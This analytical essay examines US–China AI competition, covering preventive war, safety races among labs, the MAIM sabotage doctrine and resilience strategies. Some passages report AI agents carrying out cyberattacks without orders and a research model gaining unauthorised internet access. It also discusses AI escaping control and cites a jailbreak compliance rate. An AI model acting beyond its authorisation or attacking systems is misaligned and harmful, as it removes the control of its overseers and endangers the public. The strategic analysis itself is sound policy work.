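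In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were foremost in President Kennedy's mind. That July, Kennedy asked his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike.

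A State Department study completed that October was much less alarming. It concluded that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive. It predicted that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between China and the United States, and that Washington would go on facing much the same kinds of border clashes and communist insurgencies. The study recommended no change of policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably.

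The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) probably gives the study too much credit, since President Johnson's advisers were still considering an attack in September 1964. They decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack on the sites they considered most important might not have prevented the test.

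The decision not to attack fits the commitment model well. Kennedy worried about a large shift in power, while the State Department expected a small one, and an attack risked a wider war for a gain that might not last. Almost two decades' experience with nuclear weapons also helped officials judge how much a Chinese bomb would change, but nobody has such experience with superintelligence.

But the United States held back under Johnson, as it had under Truman, even though its rival could not yet strike American cities. To attack China's AI programme today, a president would have to expect a much larger shift in power than Johnson's advisers did, or believe the attack would stay limited.

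### Preventive attacks on AI development

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to study whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They judged the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms and concluded that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

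The worked example suggests why a monopoly might be more dangerous than parity. With a war cost of 1.5, an equal attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to below 43 percent. A leader with an 80 percent chance attacks if it expects that chance to fall below 76 percent. The leader has more to lose, and its better odds let it bear a war cost of up to 7, compared with 4 for an equal. The United States might therefore be the attacker. If it won the race but did not trust its lead to last, it would have a reason to strike China's laboratories before they caught up.

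In *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) lists the revised report's four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

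Whether an attack would work is a serious problem for the attacker. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the researchers' knowledge, and the victim might have copies of its models elsewhere. An attack that gained only a year would leave the attacker facing the same shift in power, with an angrier rival. Burdette and Demelash recommend making such attacks still less rewarding by spreading AI development across many hardened data centres. (Whether states should instead leave themselves open to sabotage is a question for "Ways of holding a balance: sabotage threats, resilience and verification".)

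The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Burdette and Demelash: commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. They disagree partly because Burdette and Demelash consider AGI, while the post is about superintelligence. If superintelligence would leave a rival at the winner's mercy, the calculation with −20 applies. If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, the loser would face worse bargains but not subjugation, and the damage from a nuclear war should be enough to prevent war.

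Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks major war between great powers will remain the easiest kind to deter. He is more concerned about smaller attacks, such as hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Some of these attacks also take so few resources that even a tiny chance of success could make them worth trying. They match the cases in the worked example where the attacker loses little by attacking, so a shift of a few points is enough to make an attack worthwhile. A small attack could still lead to a large war, particularly if the victim learned who was responsible.

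Mueller also points out that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let American companies do the expensive work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would destroy what its spies were trying to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But relying on copying makes sense only while China believes it can catch up. If AI began to improve too fast to copy, China would have less reason to wait.

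### When beliefs run ahead of reality

Leaders act on what they expect, so a shift in power does not have to be real to cause a war. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than the actual pace of progress. A country might attack to stop a superweapon that its rival could never have built. It might also do nothing about a real one. Rendall and colleagues predict that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

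Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is Mueller's example of a disastrous war begun in strategic desperation. Washington had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese planners knew their fleet would weaken as its reserves ran down. They attacked a country with a far larger economy because waiting looked worse. American controls on advanced chips are much less drastic, since China can make its own chips and an AI industry can survive on fewer of them. But the controls are also meant to widen the gap between the two countries over time, and American companies say so openly.

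*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, expects China to watch American AI closely and to learn a good deal about it through espionage. Beijing's beliefs about American AI should therefore be fairly accurate. The paper adds that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Their scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely for now. But it could also make the eventual shock greater, because a government that changed its mind late would have little time for any response other than an attack.

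Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that explaining AI's importance to leaders may make them more likely to attack over it. But keeping them ignorant would also leave them unprepared for accidents and misuse. Mueller advises that a country leading the race should avoid overselling what AGI could do for it militarily. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because companies have strong commercial reasons to oversell the technology.

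That advice has become harder to follow since he wrote it in 2025, because AI progress appears to have accelerated. If it has, playing it down would mislead the American public as well as Beijing. But the claim that a lead would let America dominate everyone else rests on much weaker evidence, and it is the claim most likely to frighten a rival into attacking.

### Bids for dominance and fragile parity

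The commitment problem is most severe when a country openly seeks dominance. A country that announces it will use superintelligence to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them is telling them to expect the −20 outcome. Its rivals then have a reason to attack before it succeeds, and if it does succeed, it has a reason to attack anyone who might catch up. A steady lead of a year or so is less provocative, as long as the follower believes that its nuclear weapons still protect it and that the gap will not suddenly grow.

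Parity today does not rule out a large shift in power next year, but an even race does not by itself make attacking attractive. Suppose two countries each keep half of this year's benefit, and next year each has an even chance of winning everything or being subjugated. If that gamble is worth −5 and next year's payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (−5), or −4. Attacking is worth −5 − c, where c is the losses from fighting, because war would bring the same gamble sooner and add those losses.

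The danger comes when one side decides it is losing. If it thinks its rival has a 75 percent chance of winning the race, waiting is worth −10.75, and attacking is better if the losses from it are below 5.75. Both countries could reach this conclusion at once if each believed the other had made a secret breakthrough. At least one would be mistaken, but both would have a reason to attack.

Parity is also fragile if striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but each fear being shot in the back. Suppose whichever country attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning, and war costs each country 1.5. Going first is then worth 6, twice their combined costs, so no division of the benefits would make peace better than attacking for both countries. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced such an extreme case,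 even in 1914. More commonly, a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle. AI that was much better at attacking networks than defending them could have that effect, even between two countries with identical capabilities.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in the same volume as Mueller's essay, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when neither side knows how close the other is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Openness would reduce mutual pessimism by letting each side see that the other had made no secret breakthrough. Speed is harder to defend, because Powell's work suggests that the same total shift in power is more dangerous when it happens quickly. Openness could also do harm if it revealed that one country was about to win, because the other would know it had little time left and would need a better option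 than attacking.

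## Whether close competition makes AI development less safe

Rough parity could lead to disaster even if it keeps the peace between the United States and China. If either country would fall behind after a short delay, both may skip safety tests, and the resulting AI could escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Deterrence would not prevent this, because neither government would have intended it.

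In *2028*, Anthropic supports a longer American lead by arguing that close competition makes AI development less safe. If Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, it expects companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing. Governments might also put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic adds evidence that labs in China are less careful. By 2025 only three of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

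This is good evidence that practices differ, but it does not show that close competition caused the difference. American labs were only months ahead in the same race and were more careful. Chinese labs may have had less money for safety work or less pressure from customers and regulators. A longer American lead would not give Chinese models better safeguards, though it would put the models without them further behind the frontier.

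### A model in which a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ, with every level equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

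A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is more skilled by an amount Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

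s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 60 percent, as does halving the enmity to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.2 with the same lead, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

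If the two teams are exactly level, disaster is certain in the model at any enmity above zero. Each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until neither takes any. This result supports Anthropic's argument, but it depends on both teams knowing that even a tiny cut in safety will decide the race.

The result changes if neither team knows even its own skill, because a small cut in safety then makes winning only slightly more likely. Two teams in this position choose a safety level of µ/(2e), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams.

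| µ | Enmity | Teams know no skill levels | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the middle row, two teams with equal prospects can be completely safe, as long as they don't know who is ahead. This makes Kreps's proposal for a more open race look riskier. Openness might reassure two governments that neither has made a secret breakthrough, but two bitter rivals could also learn from it that the race is close enough to win by cutting corners. When enmity is lower, openness is safer than each side knowing only its own position.

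American and Chinese labs know from published AI models roughly where they stand, but not what the other side has yet to release, so their situation is somewhere between the last two columns. The model also assumes that each team chooses its precautions only once and that the winner gets everything, so it is more useful for showing which changes help than for estimating the danger.

### When a closer race is safer

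In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a race between evenly matched states can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and the first to deploy it successfully wins. Each state can wait or deploy at any point. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster gives both states a loss of 1, while losing the race gives a loss of e, which is less than 1. A state that learns enough can deploy the technology with no risk, but its rival may win while it waits.

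A country that is behind has to get as much performance as it can from limited knowledge. Suppose that deploying now gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it caught up first, it could achieve the same performance with only a 1 percent chance of disaster, which would raise its chance of winning to 39 percent.

Whether the trailing side gambles depends on its enmity, meaning how much it hates losing. In this example, it will lose if it does nothing. With enmity of 0.5, the expected gain from deploying is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected loss from the added risk of disaster is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It therefore gambles, and the world would be safer if it caught up. With enmity of 0.2, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it waits. If it then catches up and has an even chance of winning, deploying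 the safer version becomes worthwhile. The closer race is more dangerous in this case because the trailing side's risk of causing a disaster rises from zero to 1 percent.

A closer race therefore tends to reduce the danger when the rivals are bitter enemies and the follower is good enough to win by taking risks, but to increase it when enmity is moderate or the follower is too far behind to have much chance. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous follower to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner, whereas a runner who is far behind gives up.

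China is months behind and has excellent engineers, so it could become such a follower if its leaders came to see an American victory as a catastrophe. If the American lead were much longer, they might give up the race, which would make accidents less likely, but they might also have a reason to launch a preventive attack. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk of disaster in this model and often reduces it.

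One experiment weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people to play a racing game. Each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

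The experiment supported neither of its two main predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Being ahead made players more careful, at least when both had just played Safe, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game did not test how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

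### Whether anyone spends a lead on caution

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government wants to use its lead that way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress, President Trump insisted, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

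By then, American companies had been ahead of Chinese ones for more than three years. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. He thinks today's models are far better for studying those dangers. If he is right, a country with a lead should wait to slow down until the extra time is most useful, but it could also keep putting off the slowdown until it was too late.

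The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents had alarmed Amodei, who feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His company has already committed to admitting the outside evaluators he proposed. Their access could make a slowdown easier to verify, but would not by itself slow AI development.

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that a company with close rivals will never stop. But they were short compared with an American lead of four to eight months, and the September pause was a response to a specific failure.

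White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that other major developers backed Amodei's proposal, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, and that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in limits that would keep its rivals from catching up. This interest is a reason to have governments set the limits, as Karpf wants, but it does not make slowing down a bad idea.

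### The race among American companies

A national lead would not reduce the number of teams, since the United States could be two years ahead of China and still have several companies racing one another. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied. A model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. These figures assume that teams know one another's capabilities, that each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and that capability can affect who wins as much as skimping on safety can.

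*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this domestic race. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the market but also raises the risk of catastrophe, which its rivals share. The model covers the period from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

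Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. If every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, the chance would fall only to about 54 percent. If just one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way to that pace.

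Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model does not predict how likely a catastrophe is. He also set its parameters so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The model's comparison of policies is more useful than the individual numbers. In the model, a common limit works much better than one company's restraint because it removes the fear of being overtaken.

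The companies have not agreed to such a limit. In late September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not address speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

A national lead might make it easier for the US government to impose a common limit on American AI companies, because it would have less fear of China overtaking them while they complied. The government would still have to enact the limit. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support.

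### How seeking a lead can make the rival race

So far this section has treated the rival's determination to race as fixed, but American policy may affect it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that both governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which are supposed to justify an American race to build it, make such a race self-defeating.

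One argument is that a rival facing decisive defeat would have a strong reason to attack the American project unless one of three things were true. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have much less reason to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

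This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a decisive lead and hopes to use part of it to proceed more cautiously. It is less of a problem for a lead of 12 to 24 months that China believes it could survive. Such a lead might leave some time for safety without provoking an attack, but it would not be decisive, and the case for racing would be weaker too.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might accept a risk of human extinction. American leaders might, for example, see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will choose to build. But they should hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent. And if American racing raised that chance, their own policy would be creating the threat that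 led them to build.

Some researchers describe AI competition between the US and China as a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone brought 9 points instead of 2, the chance would have to exceed one in two. Their optimism about mutual restraint therefore depends on winning being worth little, and a government that expected to control its AI safely would probably value winning much more highly.

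Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers in an AI race. The United States might lose the race despite being ahead now. War might break out, partly because governments would disagree about who was stronger and might hand more nuclear decisions to machines. People might lose control of AI, because a race would leave less time for alignment research, take staff and money away from it, and make cooperation with China harder.

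One concern is that competition will lead developers to cut corners and loosen restraints on their systems. This concern is based partly on *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, an essay by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage that appeared in the same volume as Fearon's essay on nuclear deterrence. If a company finds worrying behaviour just before a release, it can spend a month retraining the system and keep most of its lead when its rival is a year behind, but it would lose the whole lead if the rival were only a month behind.

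With several developers, one developer's mistake may be enough to cause harm. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent, compared with 19 percent for two developers. Rendall and his co-authors call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. The problem arises whether or not the countries are evenly matched, as long as several developers can build the dangerous model.

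They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, judging by its public words and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance. China could have a secret programme that this public evidence doesn't reveal, and Chinese companies are clearly trying to catch up. But competing for customers is different from running a state project to build superintelligence first. If China has not yet begun such a project, an openly declared American one could persuade it to start.

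Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country may have good reason to race if it is sure its rival will. But they consider such certainty implausible and think that deterrence and cooperation can change the rival's choice.

### Parity that both countries accept

Two countries can have equal AI capabilities while each tries desperately to pull ahead, or because neither thinks a decisive lead is worth the danger. The neck-and-neck race Anthropic describes is the first kind of parity. Most advocates of parity mean the second, but American policy alone cannot bring it about.

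In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of only 0.1 and enmity of 1 produce a 90 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.1, the chance is zero. A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent has less to fear from second place, so secure nuclear forces could make AI development safer as well as preventing war. Companies would still compete for customers, though, and a national policy of restraint would not reduce their enmity.

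A race could also slow down if no one could pull ahead. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every discovery slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none can gain a lead and each bears the full risk that its research adds. A joint American and Chinese laboratory might have a similar effect. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. If only American companies published, their discoveries would help Chinese competitors without giving them the same reason to slow down.

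Sharing only safety research is easier to defend, because neither country benefits if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also cite Brundage and Grace Werner for the idea that sharing safety research would signal a desire to avoid a race.

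Even making the technology safer can backfire if the improvement is small. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, rivals with fairly low enmity hold back their most powerful technology when each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 percent, they use it at every stage. Reducing the danger from 21 to 15 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large safety improvements avoid this problem, as do limits on deployment that stay in force while the technology improves.

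Each country would also have to believe that the other was obeying such limits. If either suspected that the other's pause applied only to public models, it would have a reason to resume racing in secret.

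## Ways of holding a balance: sabotage threats, resilience and verification

Two countries that are level in AI may not stay level. One may get more chips, make a discovery the other hasn't, or automate its research sooner. Anyone who wants parity to last has to explain what would stop a country from pulling far ahead, or why its rival would be safe if it did.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

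*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a superpower would be in danger whether its rival kept control of a superintelligence or lost it, so it would act to stop the rival from building one. If both countries understand this, the threat of sabotage should deter each from trying.

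The threat escalates in steps. A government that suspected a rival of seeking dominance would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If the rival carried on, the government would move to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show that the government was willing to take the next one, and would give the rival a chance to stop.

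Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, replying to critics in AI Frontiers, argue that sabotage is quite feasible for now. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that labs racing to build better AI would rather spend on research.

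Under MAIM, a country that is well behind in AI can still hold back the leader if it can sabotage the leader's data centres. It would preserve rough parity by limiting how far ahead any country could get, without helping the follower catch up.

### Striking first instead of striking back

Cold War deterrence relied on threats to retaliate. A country with a secure second strike could wait for an attack before responding, and an attack would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a country has to sabotage its rival's AI project on the basis of a forecast, before the rival has harmed it. It can't safely wait for better evidence, because a rival that finishes a superintelligence may be able to block the sabotage.

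Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses Cold War logic. In his view, the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the United States has since gone to war with it.

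In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear culprit that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because it saw an imminent threat, not to retaliate for an attack, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody could tell who was responsible. But the rival has to know that the risk is real, and a lab that blames a bug for a failed training run learns nothing about that risk from the failure.

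MAIM also differs from nuclear strategy on protection. A country that hides its missiles well makes both sides safer, but under MAIM a country that protects its data centres alarms its rival, because it may be preparing a bid for dominance that nobody could stop. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore discourage heavy protection and compare this with the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. But if Chinese agents can sabotage a data centre, they can probably also steal from it, and perhaps so can criminals or terrorists. That would make it harder to achieve another of the strategy's aims, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

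Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to mutual deterrence, since it would slow both countries down and spare them the other dangers of a race. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. AI itself could make projects this resistant, because a model that is good at finding flaws in other people's software can also help a lab fix its own.

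### Deciding when to attack

A state that threatens sabotage must specify what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research as opposed to research in which AI helps people. It would be hard to tell when research had crossed from one to the other. At Google DeepMind and Anthropic, AI already does much of the work while people still direct it. If the human share of the work fell to 50 percent, and then to 10, a rival would have to choose the figure at which to attack, and it would need the company's internal records to know when that figure had been reached.

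In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect governments to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because nobody could be sure when the critical moment had come.

A simple calculation supports their worry. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is about to make a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. The chance that a reported bid is real is then

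0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1)

or about 16 percent. A government that attacked whenever its agencies reported a bid would be wrong about five times in six. If the agencies cut their rate of false alarms to 1 percent, about a third of their reports would still be wrong. False alarms do so much damage here because real bids are rare.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Some evidence points the other way, since IAPS expects Chinese spies to learn a good deal about American AI. But to avoid a mistaken attack, China would have to know what a lab was *not* doing, which is harder than stealing a document about what it was doing.

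David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. A rival that needs three months to notice and decide would have plenty of time to act if the process took a year, but would be too late if it took six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could agree on an earlier trigger if necessary. That would give rivals more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research and so produce more false alarms.

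They also deny that deterrence needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid had failed, whereas a lab could pass a milestone in automated research without its rival noticing, or the rival could wrongly believe that the lab had passed one.

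The best reply from MAIM's defenders is that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without the doctrine. MAIM should therefore be compared with a race in which each country improvises its own sabotage. Agreed steps and regular talks would probably be safer than improvising. But a public doctrine could make things worse if a government felt it had to carry out a threat it had made openly.

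### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that anyone would believe a threat to do so. A saboteur that knew which few data centres were training the most advanced model might not need to destroy hundreds. Wildeford and Delaney, along with Abecassis, add that governments might lack the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on a rival's technology, even when much less is at stake. This is a good reason to think the plans would be ready, but a weaker reason to think a president would approve an open attack on a nuclear-armed country.

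Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a country from racing. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that stops its AI programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Suppose that winning is worth 100, being sabotaged is worth minus 10 because of wasted money and damage, and holding back is worth nothing. The country should race if its chance of evading sabotage is above 9 percent. If holding back were worth 20, because the country could see that its rival was holding back too, it should race only if that chance was above 27 percent. To raise the threshold that far through sabotage alone, the saboteurs would have to inflict a loss of 37.5, nearly four times as much.

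Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push the rival towards safer ones. They also argue that the rival would use up resources protecting its projects, and that if it did so while refusing to talk, it would reveal that it meant to dominate. That last inference is shaky, because a country might protect its data centres only out of fear of the sabotage that MAIM threatens, and its rival would see the same defences either way.

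They do not think threats are enough in the long run. The minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they say the more stable versions include inspections and enforcement. They hope deterrence would keep the peace for some years while governments set these up. On this view, the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to negotiate, and MAIM's success depends heavily on whether the two sides can verify what they agree to.

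### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would make attacks pointless instead of threatening them. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a moment when it must strike or submit. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller disasters, such as an engineered disease, an attack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. The cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out without orders are an example of the last kind.

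Under this plan, the United States would adopt a formal doctrine of not attacking China's AI programme and would seek the same promise from Beijing. They could work together against threats that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid appearing to want to subjugate others.

American intelligence agencies would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and about AI accidents and misuse anywhere. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

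The plan centres on resilience. The United States would spread out, protect and conceal parts of its AI industry so that no first strike could cripple it. It would also strengthen its computer networks, infrastructure and disaster recovery, and prepare people to keep working during a disruption. If it could withstand an attack and retaliate in many ways, a rival would gain little by attacking. Mazarr sees this as the true equivalent of a secure second strike.

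Two other RAND papers develop the idea. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take the idea of riding out an attack from nuclear planning and apply it to the AI industry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience would help a country compete even if nobody attacked it. Jackson measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and thinks well-prepared countries will do better by this measure. This makes the plan more attractive, because improvements such as a better-defended hospital network are useful whatever China intends.

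The promises not to attack are the weakest part, because a country that pulled ahead could break them. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough by themselves. They become more believable if attacks would achieve little, so they depend on resilience.

Staying even could also bring back the race that Mazarr wants to avoid. If each government invests enough to be sure it won't fall behind, and each assumes the worst about the other's progress, both will keep speeding up. He proposes no limit that would stop them.

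The larger problem is that protecting data centres protects every project in them, including a bid for dominance. If AI began to improve very quickly in one of them, the rival would have no good way to interrupt it. Resilient Equilibrium therefore works worst in the situation for which Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM. MAIM is weaker if progress is gradual, because there may never be a clear moment to act, only a long period in which both countries are ready to attack. A government's choice between the two should depend largely on how fast it expects AI to improve. The acceleration in 2026 makes it harder to be confident in Mazarr's assumption, though protecting infrastructure remains sensible in either case.

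### What inspectors could count

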